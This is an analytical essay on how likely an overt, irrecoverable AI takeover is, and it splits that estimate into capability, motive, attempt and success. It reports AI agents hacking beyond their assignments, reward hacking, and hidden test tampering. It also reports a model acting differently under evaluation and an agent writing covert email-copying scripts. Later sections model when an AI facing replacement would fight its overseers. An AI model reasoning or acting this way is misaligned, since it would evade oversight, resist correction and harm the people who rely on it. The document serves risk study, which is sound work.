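# How likely is an overt, irrecoverable AI takeover, and how easily could it be prevented?

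## What is being estimated

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event after which artificial intelligence systems, instead of humans, decide what happens on Earth, and humans cannot stop them. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, trace worry about such a takeover to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 of thinking machines that might "take control", and its present form to work since the early 2000s by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others.

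For decades the question was theoretical, because no system could do much on its own. AI companies now sell agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company, Hugging Face. People disagree about whether events like this could ever grow into a takeover. Expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In a 2023 review of the evidence, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident in either direction.

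Some people accept that AI could openly and irreversibly take over, but think this is unlikely or that modest effort would prevent it. They therefore think humanity has a better chance of survival than the warnings suggest. Others consider such a takeover one of the most likely ways for humanity to lose control of its future. Nearly all the key terms in this dispute have more than one meaning.

### What counts as a takeover

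Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (the training method behind modern chatbots) and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a usable definition of takeover in November 2026. In the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Christiano and Wiblin have published, he described it as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots in the same sense that humans today call the shots". His test is whether an ordinary citizen or Donald Trump would both be as ineffective at stopping the systems as a private person trying to stop the US military.

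An AI system that empties bank accounts, or holds a city's power grid until engineers retake it a week later, has not taken over in this sense. A takeover also need not kill anyone. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after, but he would call the outcome a takeover even if everyone lived, because it would end human self-determination.

The definition specifies an outcome but leaves open how it comes about. In an overt takeover, AI systems act openly against human institutions, and people recognise the action as hostile while it happens. For example, if systems running much of a country's computing locked out their operators, seized the country's drones and threatened anyone who cut the electricity, people would know within hours that they were under attack.

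In a covert takeover, humans notice late or never. For example, AI systems that do most of the programming at an AI company might give each new model a hidden preference for their own aims. The new models might then run banks, ministries and armies, and officials would find out only when an order to shut them down had no effect.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use that term for a process in which AI replaces human labour and thought step by step, without any seizure of power. This weakens people's ability to steer their societies through voting and consumer choice. A firm takes one such step when it hands its investment decisions to AI because its competitors have done so.

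Real cases could mix these. A takeover that AI systems prepare in secret and finish by force is still overt, because people would recognise the final move. In an October interview with reporters, covered in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano listed escaping human control, undermining it and fighting openly as separate things future systems might do. Since overt takeover is only one kind of takeover, any estimate for takeover in general is an upper limit on the estimate for overt takeover.

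"Loss of control", the phrase that governments and laboratories prefer, is broader still. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a distinction between passive loss of control, where people delegate important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or trust, and active loss of control, where AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. Overt takeover is a form of active loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if malfunctioning agents disrupted payments, transport and communications so badly that nobody was in charge. If a group of people use AI to seize power for themselves, that is a human coup rather than an AI takeover, however much of it the AI carries out.

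### Recoverable and irrecoverable losses

Even an overt takeover might not last. Soldiers might retake the data centres after a month, or the AI systems might come into conflict with each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on this distinction. After an extremely costly failure, humans have learned something and can still correct course, whereas nothing they later learn or decide can undo an irrecoverable one.

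Published definitions do not agree on which of these they cover. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that a loss of control is permanent, while the one in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report requires that there be no clear path back. They rate twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, and sort them into three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the example. The scheme is helpful for the less serious cases, but its strict category combines severity with permanence. Stix and colleagues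 also leave human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain, so the scheme has no obvious place for an outcome in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose power.

It seems sensible to interpret "cannot undo" loosely and count a takeover as irrecoverable when there is no realistic way back, without requiring proof that recovery is impossible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a stable global totalitarian regime under which a successful revolution remains possible but very unlikely. Strictly speaking, humanity would keep its potential, but in expectation it would have lost most of it.

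Recoverable catastrophe, permanent disempowerment and extinction are distinct outcomes, though people often mention them together. If an AI-assisted pandemic killed a billion people but governments survived and rebuilt, it would be among the worst disasters in history, but a recoverable one. If AI systems seized power without killing anyone and kept it, humanity would be permanently disempowered. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that extinction needs a separate argument. People live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, so someone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and biological survival would all fail. They add that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path.

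"Survival" is also ambiguous. Some writers mean only that humans do not die out. Forethought's *Better Futures* uses "Surviving" to mean avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. For a question about takeover, the useful meaning is that humanity avoids both extinction and permanent loss of control, because if survival meant only avoiding extinction, a bloodless and permanent takeover would count as survival.

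### Would powerful AI mean powerless humans?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales thinks the claim that powerful AI systems would disempower humans needs its own argument. Much writing on the subject argues that AI systems will become very powerful and treats disempowerment as the obvious consequence. Bales assumes for the sake of discussion that AI systems will seek and gain power, and asks what would follow for people.

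Whether humans lose power when AI gains it depends on the kind of power. Writers on takeover usually mean whatever helps with many different aims, such as money, computing or energy, and they call the pursuit of it power-seeking. Bales calls this kind power-to, and one party can gain it without another losing out. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth while everybody else gains health. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. It is always held over someone, but it can be held with their consent and for their good, as a basketball coach may hold it over a team. The argument that AI will gain power and humans must therefore lose it is invalid, because it starts with power-to and ends with power-over.

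Bales describes three kinds of loss that humans might suffer. Under *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power over them. *Incapacitation* takes away their capacity to build decent lives. *Disenfranchisement* leaves humanity without influence over the shape of civilisation. Takeover in Christiano's sense is closest to disenfranchisement, but disenfranchisement can happen without it. Bales imagines AI systems that build a civilisation across the galaxy while humans go on running most of the Earth. Humanity would have no say in the overall course of events, but by Christiano's definition this would not be a takeover.

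Bales sets out two better arguments than the quick one. AI systems might subdue people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. The systems would then have to be in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to still need or fear them. The argument is also strongest if force works better than trade, which Bales thinks is far from inevitable. Even the winner of a war suffers losses, people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled, and in a world of many competing systems, some might ally with humans.

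The other argument, which does not require a Goldilocks zone, is that a system with insatiable goals spanning vast times and distances could take the resources people live on even if it neither needed nor feared people. Since a system with modest goals would have little reason to do this, the argument depends mainly on whether future AI will have insatiable ones, which Bales regards as an open empirical question. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if one grants the assumptions of Yudkowsky and Bostrom and notably weaker if one does not, and that the arguments for those assumptions remain speculative.

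Bales argues about what would have to be true for an AI takeover to happen and does not claim to measure how likely one is. The argument does show which claims need evidence. Proof that AI will be rich, numerous and clever would establish that it has power-to, but would by itself be weak evidence for a takeover.

### "Unlikely" and "easy to avert"

The reassuring claim about overt takeover combines two claims. "Unlikely" means that it would probably not happen even if people made only the effort they would make anyway. "Easy to avert" means that it might well happen by default, but that available measures requiring little effort would stop it.

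A takeover could be unlikely but hard to prevent, or likely but easy to prevent. A ten-kilometre asteroid is very unlikely to hit Earth this century, but nobody has a proven way to deflect one. Cholera is likely in a city that drinks untreated river water, but chlorinating the water is a cheap way to prevent it. For AI, to use invented numbers, the chance of takeover might be 2% under ordinary effort, all of it from a training failure that no known measure makes less likely. Or it might be 40% by default and 1% with a precaution that delays each company by a few weeks. The risk is lower in the second case only if the companies take the precaution.

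People do not always say which claim they are making. Bales guesses that AI will not insatiably seek power, partly because he doubts the arguments that it will and partly because he expects people to act against the risk. An essay in Noema is clearer. It calls extinction through a rogue superintelligence possible but unlikely, and favors spending effort on nearer problems. *Success without dignity* supports neither claim in full. It sees a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even if the fields working on the problem hardly grow and produce no great surprises, but a nontrivial chance may still be a poor one. Haggstrom, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, lists among the ways out a technical obstacle that halts progress, an alignment problem that turns out to be easy, and an effective moratorium. The obstacle would make a takeover unlikely without any preventive effort, whereas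 the moratorium would avert one through a sacrifice that few would call small.

The two claims also need different evidence. Judging "unlikely" requires knowing what training tends to produce, how AI systems behave when they have the opportunity to do harm, and how a conflict would go. Judging "easy to avert" requires knowing what a measure would take to implement, how much risk it removes, whether it still works against a system trying to defeat it, and whether anyone will adopt it while competitors do not. Someone who says "unlikely" should also say how much preventive effort they are assuming. Christiano's coin-flip figure, for instance, applies to a world that builds AI as quickly and easily as it can, which he hopes will not be ours.

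### The four factors

For the overt case the estimate breaks into four chances, each of which assumes a yes to the ones before it:

- C, that AI capable enough to take over comes to exist in the period in question
- M, that some of this AI wants control
- O, that it tries to get control openly
- W, that it wins, and wins for good

The chance of an irrecoverable overt takeover is the product of the four factors, C × M × O × W. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds even if the factors are not independent, because each is conditional on the earlier ones. With made-up values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the product is 0.048, or just under 5%.

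C is partly a question about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Such a system might be enough for a takeover, but so might very large numbers of weaker systems.

In M, a system "wants" control if it selects actions because they lead to control, whatever is or is not going on inside it. The usual reason for expecting this is misalignment: the system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Jha and colleagues show that researchers also call a model misaligned when it merely does a task badly or worsens some social trend, but a chatbot inventing a citation, for example, is almost no evidence about M. Reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in training or testing by a route that its designers did not intend, is more relevant. Christiano argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly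 cheat to get them. Wanting control is a further step. The argument for it is that systems will seek power because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any aim. Sienicki and Sienicki are right that not every capable system must therefore seek power, but M requires only that *some* sufficiently capable system does, which is more likely when there are many of them.

O and W tend to move in opposite directions. A patient system that acts only when it is sure of victory will seldom try but will usually succeed, so O is low and W is high. The reverse holds for a reckless system, which will try early and probably lose. Multiplying a low O from a writer who has patient systems in mind by a low W from a writer who has reckless ones in mind therefore gives a probability that is too low and describes neither kind of system.

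Sienicki and Sienicki object to any universal formula that multiplies risk factors, because it hides the differences between mechanisms. That objection is fair for a formula meant to cover all AI risk, but the four factors here cover only overt, irrecoverable takeover. They leave out covert takeover, gradual disempowerment and human misuse, each of which needs its own estimate.

Prevention works by lowering at least one factor. A moratorium lowers C, at least while it holds. Better training lowers M, and cutting M tenfold cuts the product tenfold. Well-guarded data centres and rehearsed shutdown procedures lower W. Close monitoring helps if it makes a system give up on takeover. If the system turns to hidden means instead, O falls and so does the chance of an overt takeover, but humanity's chance of survival may not improve.

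### Figures for different events

The most common error in this subject is comparing numbers that describe different events. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents a list of estimates as chances of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, and cites an estimate of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, beside them. Amodei was estimating the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and he included harm done by people, organisations and states. He did not say how much of his figure was for takeover, let alone overt takeover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise sets Amodei's number next to survey answers about "extremely bad" outcomes. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic quoted in the Hindustan Times,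 gave a figure for AI killing all humans, which excludes any takeover that leaves people alive.

"Loss of control" is the broadest term. It includes the end of human rule, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that a chatbot getting round a guardrail also technically qualifies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. There has been no takeover in Christiano's sense to date.

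Differences in periods and conditions cause the same problem, even among one person's estimates. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano gave figures in September for a catastrophic loss of control within one year and within three. In November he gave even odds of a takeover if the industry goes as fast as it can. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also attributes to him a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow a government will exist within a year, a figure Zvi repeats in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). That last figure is an estimate of C alone and doesn't account for M, O or W.

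## Whether AI systems would want control

The second factor, M, is the chance that some AI able to take over also wants to. In Christiano's scenario, as Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) recounts it, having a goal is enough to make an AI want control, even if it doesn't hate people. An old argument holds that almost any capable agent with a goal would want control, regardless of how people had built it. Christiano's own argument instead depends on how AI companies train their models today.

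### The argument from goals

The old argument goes by the name of instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known forms, and it runs roughly like this:

1. The system has a goal and chooses actions by how much they help with it.
2. The goal concerns the far future or the world at large, so there is nearly always more to do for it.
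3. Money, computing power and energy help with almost any such goal. So does staying switched on with the goal unchanged.
4. Systems with very different goals will therefore pursue the same few means.
5. People own most of the resources and can switch the system off, so control over people would help as well.

An AI system could come into conflict with people even if its goals don't look hostile. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want, since everything could be a red cube, but they would be rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

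Step 5 establishes only a preference. V(control) is how well the system's goal would fare if the system were in charge, and V(comply) is how well it would fare if the system kept working under people. The system wants control if V(control) is greater than V(comply). Whether it tries for control also depends on its odds of success and on what happens if it fails, which O covers.

The size of the gap between the two values depends on steps 1 and 2. In Grace's example, a chess player whose main aim is to win the current game, with the clock running, would be foolish to stop and collect resources that might improve their play. Similarly, an AI system with a short-term goal would gain little from taking control of the world.

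Philosophers have also disputed the claim that an AI would seek power almost whatever its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found some of the predicted tendencies: the agent favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. But he found no general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself, and concluded that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

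In the best-known mathematical version of the argument, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that in certain simplified environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open. David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) argues that the leading theorems of this kind fall short of showing that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. Part of the gap is that keeping options open is what Bales calls power-to, and a robot can do it without affecting anyone, for example by avoiding a dead-end corridor.

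A defender of the classical argument can reply that an AI's goals won't be random. Companies train their systems for long, difficult, open-ended jobs such as running a research programme, and money, computing and freedom from interruption help with those jobs. This seems right, and it restores much of step 3. But if goals come from training, training might instead produce systems that want to do the job within the rules. We can't tell which by reasoning about goals in general, so we can't use the classical argument to estimate M without evidence about training.

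### From high scores to hidden cheating

In Christiano's account, a motive for control could come from training. Developers give a model a task, grade the result, and strengthen whatever behaviour earned a good grade, including reward hacking. They penalise the cheating they catch, but according to Christiano and Wiblin, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. The people who check the work are then an obstacle to a high score. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports Christiano as saying that the systems come to look for ways to reduce human "interference", and would prefer people to be distracted, or fewer of them to be paying attention. The most thorough way for a model to protect its score would be to make people permanently unable to revoke it.

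Christiano thinks that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. In Christiano and Wiblin's summary, the main things missing were seeing humans as obstacles to overcome and the ambition to take over fully, which are the two things M is about. The incident is good evidence that current models cheat on a large scale, but much weaker evidence for the later steps.

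Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described how training might lead AI systems to want control in the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a narrow habit of writing the expected test answers straight into its programs, presumably because training had rewarded this. Later models tend more broadly to pursue whatever a grader would score highly, and they reason about graders far more than models did a few years ago. When developers discover a cheat months afterwards and train against it, they also reward cheats that would have stayed hidden for longer and under closer inspection. Greenblatt imagines systems of this kind running an AI company's research. It might be easier for them to pretend to have built a better model, and to stop the humans from finding out, than to build one.

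The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why punishment wouldn't teach the systems not to cheat. Parents punish children for stealing biscuits, he said, and few of those children grow up waiting for a chance to steal undetected. Greenblatt replied that children have social instincts from evolution and get far less training in how to get away with things. He thinks what a model learns depends on the balance between the cheating developers catch and the cheating they miss. If humans consistently fail to notice whole categories of cheating, the model may most naturally learn to cheat whenever humans can't find out.

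Patel replied that developers have tools no parent has, since they can put a million copies of a model into staged temptations and adjust it directly after each one. Greenblatt accepted this and said he would not be shocked if AI systems turned out to be really aligned by the time they automate AI research. So the two differ less on the mechanism than on how much cheating goes unnoticed, which is hard to measure.

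It is harder to explain on Christiano's account why a score-seeking system would want anything beyond the score, since it could alter the record and stop there. Zvi lists several such milder outcomes: the AI gets its reward and takes no further interest in controlling the computers, the risks deter it, or people notice in time. Greenblatt gives three reasons a system might still seek control. Companies would secure the systems that hold the scores and train models not to tamper with them, which might select for models that pursue longer-term strategies. The goal might also broaden, so that a system told to design a better phone wants the better phone itself and will do anything to get it. And if takeover ever became easy, being in charge would be useful for almost any purpose.

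The last answer is the classical argument again, and it makes whether AI systems would want control depend on how easily they could get it. The other two are guesses about how training will go, and Greenblatt offers them as possibilities. The claim that AI systems would want control looks like the weakest step in the argument from scores to takeover. Patel ended the conversation more worried about destructive cheating but still not convinced that takeover was very likely, which is a reasonable response to the argument as it stands.

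### Grace's objections

Grace first questions whether advanced AI will be goal-directed in the sense that the classical argument requires. A perfect maximiser takes every opportunity to advance its goal. Real systems lie on a spectrum from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Grace thinks many useful systems may lie near the thermostat end, and she calls these weak pseudo-agents. Such a system could tidy a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, without ever looking for strange new ways to make houses tidy.

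Grace also doubts that the market will push systems far along the spectrum. If maximisers tend to do damage whenever their instructions are slightly wrong, customers will prefer something tamer, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Some theorists expect agents with inconsistent preferences to fix them and so become more like maximisers, but Grace points out that a fix can fail. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it revalued oranges to match pears, its preferences would still be circular.

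Her essay describes what the world might look like if this objection were correct. She imagined demand mostly for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which transform an input without trying to bring anything about. That has not held up well, because companies now sell agents and compete on how long the agents can work alone. She also imagined AI systems that make strategic plans for Walmart without any urge to remake the universe for Walmart's benefit. This has held up better, since most agents in use today look more like that than like maximisers. Still, the July agents found routes to their goal that nobody had intended, which a bundle of reflexes doesn't do.

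Even a strongly goal-directed system might have acceptable goals. Grace suggests that AI trained to have human-like values will end up close to them, much as image models trained on many photographs almost never leave the nose off a face. She is responding to some theorists' argument that value is fragile, because leaving out one component, such as boredom, would ruin the future. She compares that omission to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory.

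A system can know what people want without being moved by it, which weakens the analogy. In an interview with Persuasion, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to be fatal, described user reports of a model that changed the tests instead of solving the problem, admitted the mistake when the user complained, then changed the tests again and hid that it had done so. If the reports are accurate, the model understood well enough what its user wanted but didn't act on it. Grace was also writing about systems that learn by imitating people. Developers have since added a lot of training on scores, where imitation no longer keeps the system near human behaviour. She does allow for one large exception. If a system understands its situation and only pretends to share the intended values, she says, its values could be arbitrarily far from human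 ones.

Grace adds that a small difference between an AI's values and human values might not be catastrophic, since people's values also differ and a future shaped by someone else's values need not be terrible. This is a good point about how bad the outcome would be, but it has less bearing on M. People with ordinary human values have seized countries. An AI with roughly human values might want control for similar reasons, and if it took control, that would be a takeover even if it governed kindly. Values close to human ones lower M only if they include leaving people in charge.

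Her remaining objection, that AI systems' goals may be short-term, seems the strongest. People plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, so there may be little money in building systems that plan that far. She concedes that long-term goals might arise without anybody intending them. In Greenblatt's story, for example, training against cheats discovered late favours systems that keep up a deception for longer. But a system can keep up a deception for six months without caring about the next thousand years, and if its goals extend only six months, it may have little reason to want permanent rule.

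### What tests have measured

The most relevant measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026 it gave models cybersecurity exercises with set objectives and recorded any actions the exercises did not allow. It counted 19 such actions, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, a sample of this size is consistent with a true rate of roughly 4% to 14%.

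Hindustan Times attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes a propensity for social engineering (manipulating people to get access or help). These counts alone can't be used to rank the two models, because the models may have had different numbers of runs and a single bad run can contain several actions.

In September 2026 the institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. This time the tests were entirely simulated, and the testers had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

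That is a worrying increase, more than fourfold from one model to the next. But the figures count completed attacks, so they depend on both inclination and skill. A model no more inclined to overstep than Sol, but better at hacking, would also have scored higher. Attempts per run, successful or not, would be a better measure for M. Comparing the 29.2% with the 8% from July does not show a trend either, because the two exercises were different and counted different things.

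Other evidence points the opposite way. Anthropic's audits give each new model chances to cheat or to copy itself out of the company's control. Patel noted that they have found less misbehaviour over successive generations, with some reversals, even as training on scores expanded. Greenblatt considers this good news but suspects that the models recognise most of the audits as tests. Christiano shares the suspicion, and Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports him saying that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

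Patel objected that this makes the theory hard to falsify, since good results would count as a sign of concealment. The objection is fair, and Greenblatt's best answer is that he predicted in early 2025, when models cheated often and clumsily, that bad behaviour would become less frequent while the worst cases became more serious. He says this is roughly what happened, except that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved more than its predecessor in several respects and the UK results were worse than he expected. A steady fall in both frequency and severity would have counted against his view.

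### Why overstepping is not yet wanting control

An AI system can overstep its limits to complete a task without wanting control. According to Greenblatt, the model in one of the UK exercises went outside the permitted area because it had come to believe that this would help it finish. It was pursuing the goal the testers had set, but it did not respect the limits around that goal. Hindustan Times gives this as one general reason for the year's incidents, saying that developers design agents to achieve assigned goals and that the agents do not necessarily recognise implicit boundaries.

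Some incidents have more mundane explanations. In one of Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Opus 4.7 downloaded and deleted data belonging to a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after its context was reset, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

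A case from December 2025 comes closer to instrumental convergence. Researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency and connect to outside servers. The classical argument predicts that an agent will seek resources such as computing power and outside access. Still, seeking computing power is well short of wanting to control people.

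Better evidence would come from how a model treats its overseers. Testers could run the same task many times and, in half of the runs, tell the model that a supervisor might stop it before it finishes. If the model tried to disable or mislead the supervisor only in those runs, it would be treating a person as an obstacle. If it did so across unrelated tasks, and kept the access it had gained after each task ended, that would be strong evidence that it wanted control. The strongest evidence would be a model that accepted a lower score now in return for influence later, because a system that cared only about its present score would never do that.

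Such tests should use very hard tasks. Greenblatt finds that models misbehave mostly on tasks at the edge of their ability, because on an easy task the best way to look good is to do the work. Testers would also need some assurance that the model believed the situation was real. Even then, clean results mean less than they appear to. If a model made no bid for control in 122 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4% per run at the usual 95% confidence level, and a commercial agent runs far more often than that. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* predicts some warning signs before a disaster, but ones that could easily be confusing and ambiguous, and the record of 2026 fits that description.

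### Low, middling and high values for M

M concerns whether at least one capable system wants control, so it depends on how many systems there are and how alike they are. Suppose ten developers each build one, and each system has a 10% chance of wanting control. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the systems all share the same flaws, it stays at 10%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Different companies' systems may share flaws because their models have partly shared ancestry, and traits can pass from one generation of models to the next in ways that developers don't see. For example, Greenblatt mentions that Google DeepMind traced a gloomy tendency in its models to the data used to start their training, and that the tendency remained after every visibly gloomy example was removed.

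A low estimate, say 0.1 or less, would need evidence that holds across all the leading developers. Cheating would have to become rare on hard tasks as well as easy ones, and stay rare when systems could not tell they were being tested. Alternatively, somebody might show that training on long tasks leaves systems with short-term or easily satisfied goals, as Grace suggests it could. A general sense that the idea is far-fetched would not be enough. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer, calls AI's existential risk "made-up", says it comes mainly from science fiction, and compares it to aliens landing tomorrow. But he is talking about extinction, which is narrower than takeover, and the origin of an idea does not affect what training does to a model.

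A middle value, around 0.3 to 0.6, suits someone who accepts that training produces score-seeking and some concealment but doesn't know whether this will extend to seeking control over the people who check the models. The evidence up to November 2026 fits this range best. Systems overstep their limits in a noticeable share of difficult runs, which their developers did not intend, but no test described here has found a model seeking lasting control over people.

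A high value of M, 0.8 or more, is justified if one expects developers to go as fast as they can, miss whole categories of cheating, and let AI systems train their successors with little human understanding of the process. A clear case of a model working against its overseers across unrelated tasks would also justify it, even if development were slower. But some people reach a high M by counting systems that would want control only if they could get it with little effort or risk. They should expect few of those systems to fight for control, and so should give O a lower value.

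## Whether they would fight openly for it

An AI system that wants control may choose not to fight for it. It could wait for better odds, make a deal with people or work towards control in secret. The third factor, O, is the chance that at least one capable system that wants control makes an open attempt.

### When an open attempt pays

Suppose a system chooses by expected value. V(win) is how well its goal would fare after a successful open attempt, V(fail) how well after a failed one, and V(wait) how well if it makes no attempt now. If p is its chance of winning, an attempt is worth p × V(win) + (1 − p) × V(fail). This exceeds V(wait) only if

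p > (V(wait) − V(fail)) / (V(win) − V(fail))

Suppose V(win) is 100, and V(fail) is 0 because the developer deletes the system after a failed attempt. A system that does fairly well under human control, with a V(wait) of 60, should fight only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If its developer is about to replace it with a model that has other goals, V(wait) might be only 5, and a chance above 5% is enough. A system that already gets nearly everything it wants, with a V(wait) of 95, needs a chance above 95%.

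All three systems want control, so they count equally towards M, but the one facing replacement would fight at odds the other two would never accept. The most dangerous system may therefore be a fairly weak one that would be no worse off if it fought and failed.

The value of waiting, V(wait), includes the chance to try later. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of winning today and expects a 90% chance in two years. If it is sure it will last that long with its goal unchanged, waiting gives it a 90% chance of winning, so it holds back. If it thinks it has only a 50% chance of lasting, waiting gives it a 45% chance of winning, so it should attack today.

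The system could also seek control secretly. Suppose a secret attempt has a 70% chance of success, and the developer would delete the system on discovering the attempt. The secret attempt is then worth 70, so an open attempt has to beat 70 as well as V(wait). The chance of success an open attempt needs rises from 60% to 70% for the system that does fairly well, and from 5% to 70% for the one facing replacement. It stays at 95% for the nearly content system, which would also prefer waiting to a secret attempt.

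Having a covert option can only raise the chance of success an AI would need before acting openly. If monitoring cut the hidden plan's chance of success to 10%, the system facing replacement would fight openly whenever its chance of winning was above 10%. People might still prefer an open fight, since they can respond to an attack they can see.

Nobody can measure these values for a real system, and the system might misjudge its own odds. The formula is more useful for working out which circumstances make an open attempt more likely.

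### Why both sides might reject a better deal

Political scientists have studied a similar question about states. War destroys lives and resources, so two states that could foresee the result would both do better to agree to that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that explaining a war between rational states requires showing what stops them from reaching such a deal. It isn't enough to show that one side expects to gain from fighting, or that no higher authority forbids it.

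In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI with roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing in a conflict. In his version, two sides dispute resources worth 1. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4.

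Private information can rule out such a split. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and can get better terms by exaggerating that strength. If both sides in the example believed they had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 0.56 from war, and no division of the pot could give both that much. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common between humans and AI. Scores on AI tests can't be converted into odds of victory, there are no earlier human-AI wars to learn from, and officials who think of AI as a docile tool may put their chance of winning at 100%.

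Even when both sides know the odds, they may have a commitment problem, because one of them could break the deal later. Fearon traces preventive war to this problem. A rising power cannot bind itself to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining power may prefer to fight now. Goldstein gives the example of Israel, which attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. AI may gain power faster than any state has. Some deals would also shift power themselves. For instance, an AI system that accepts an off-switch is in a weaker position the next time it bargains.

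Power shifts are a good reason to expect conflict, but a weaker reason to expect AI to start it. AI systems as a group would be the rising side, which usually does best by waiting, while people would have more reason to act early. If people shut the systems down while they still could, that would not be a takeover attempt, but the systems might attempt a takeover if they expected to be shut down.

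AI as a whole could have strong reasons to wait, but an individual model might have none. It may have more influence now than it ever will again, because a more capable successor will arrive within months. If the successor has different goals, waiting would leave the current model less able to achieve its own.

Fearon also considers indivisible stakes as a cause of war, but finds this explanation less convincing. Two states cannot both put their own prince on the same throne, but they can compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. Final authority over the Earth seems hard to share, but people could partly grant much of what an AI system would want it for, such as computing power, energy and protection from shutdown.

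Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think conflict is likely under present law, which treats AI systems as company property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to switch the system off or reprogram it. The system has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people and governments more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

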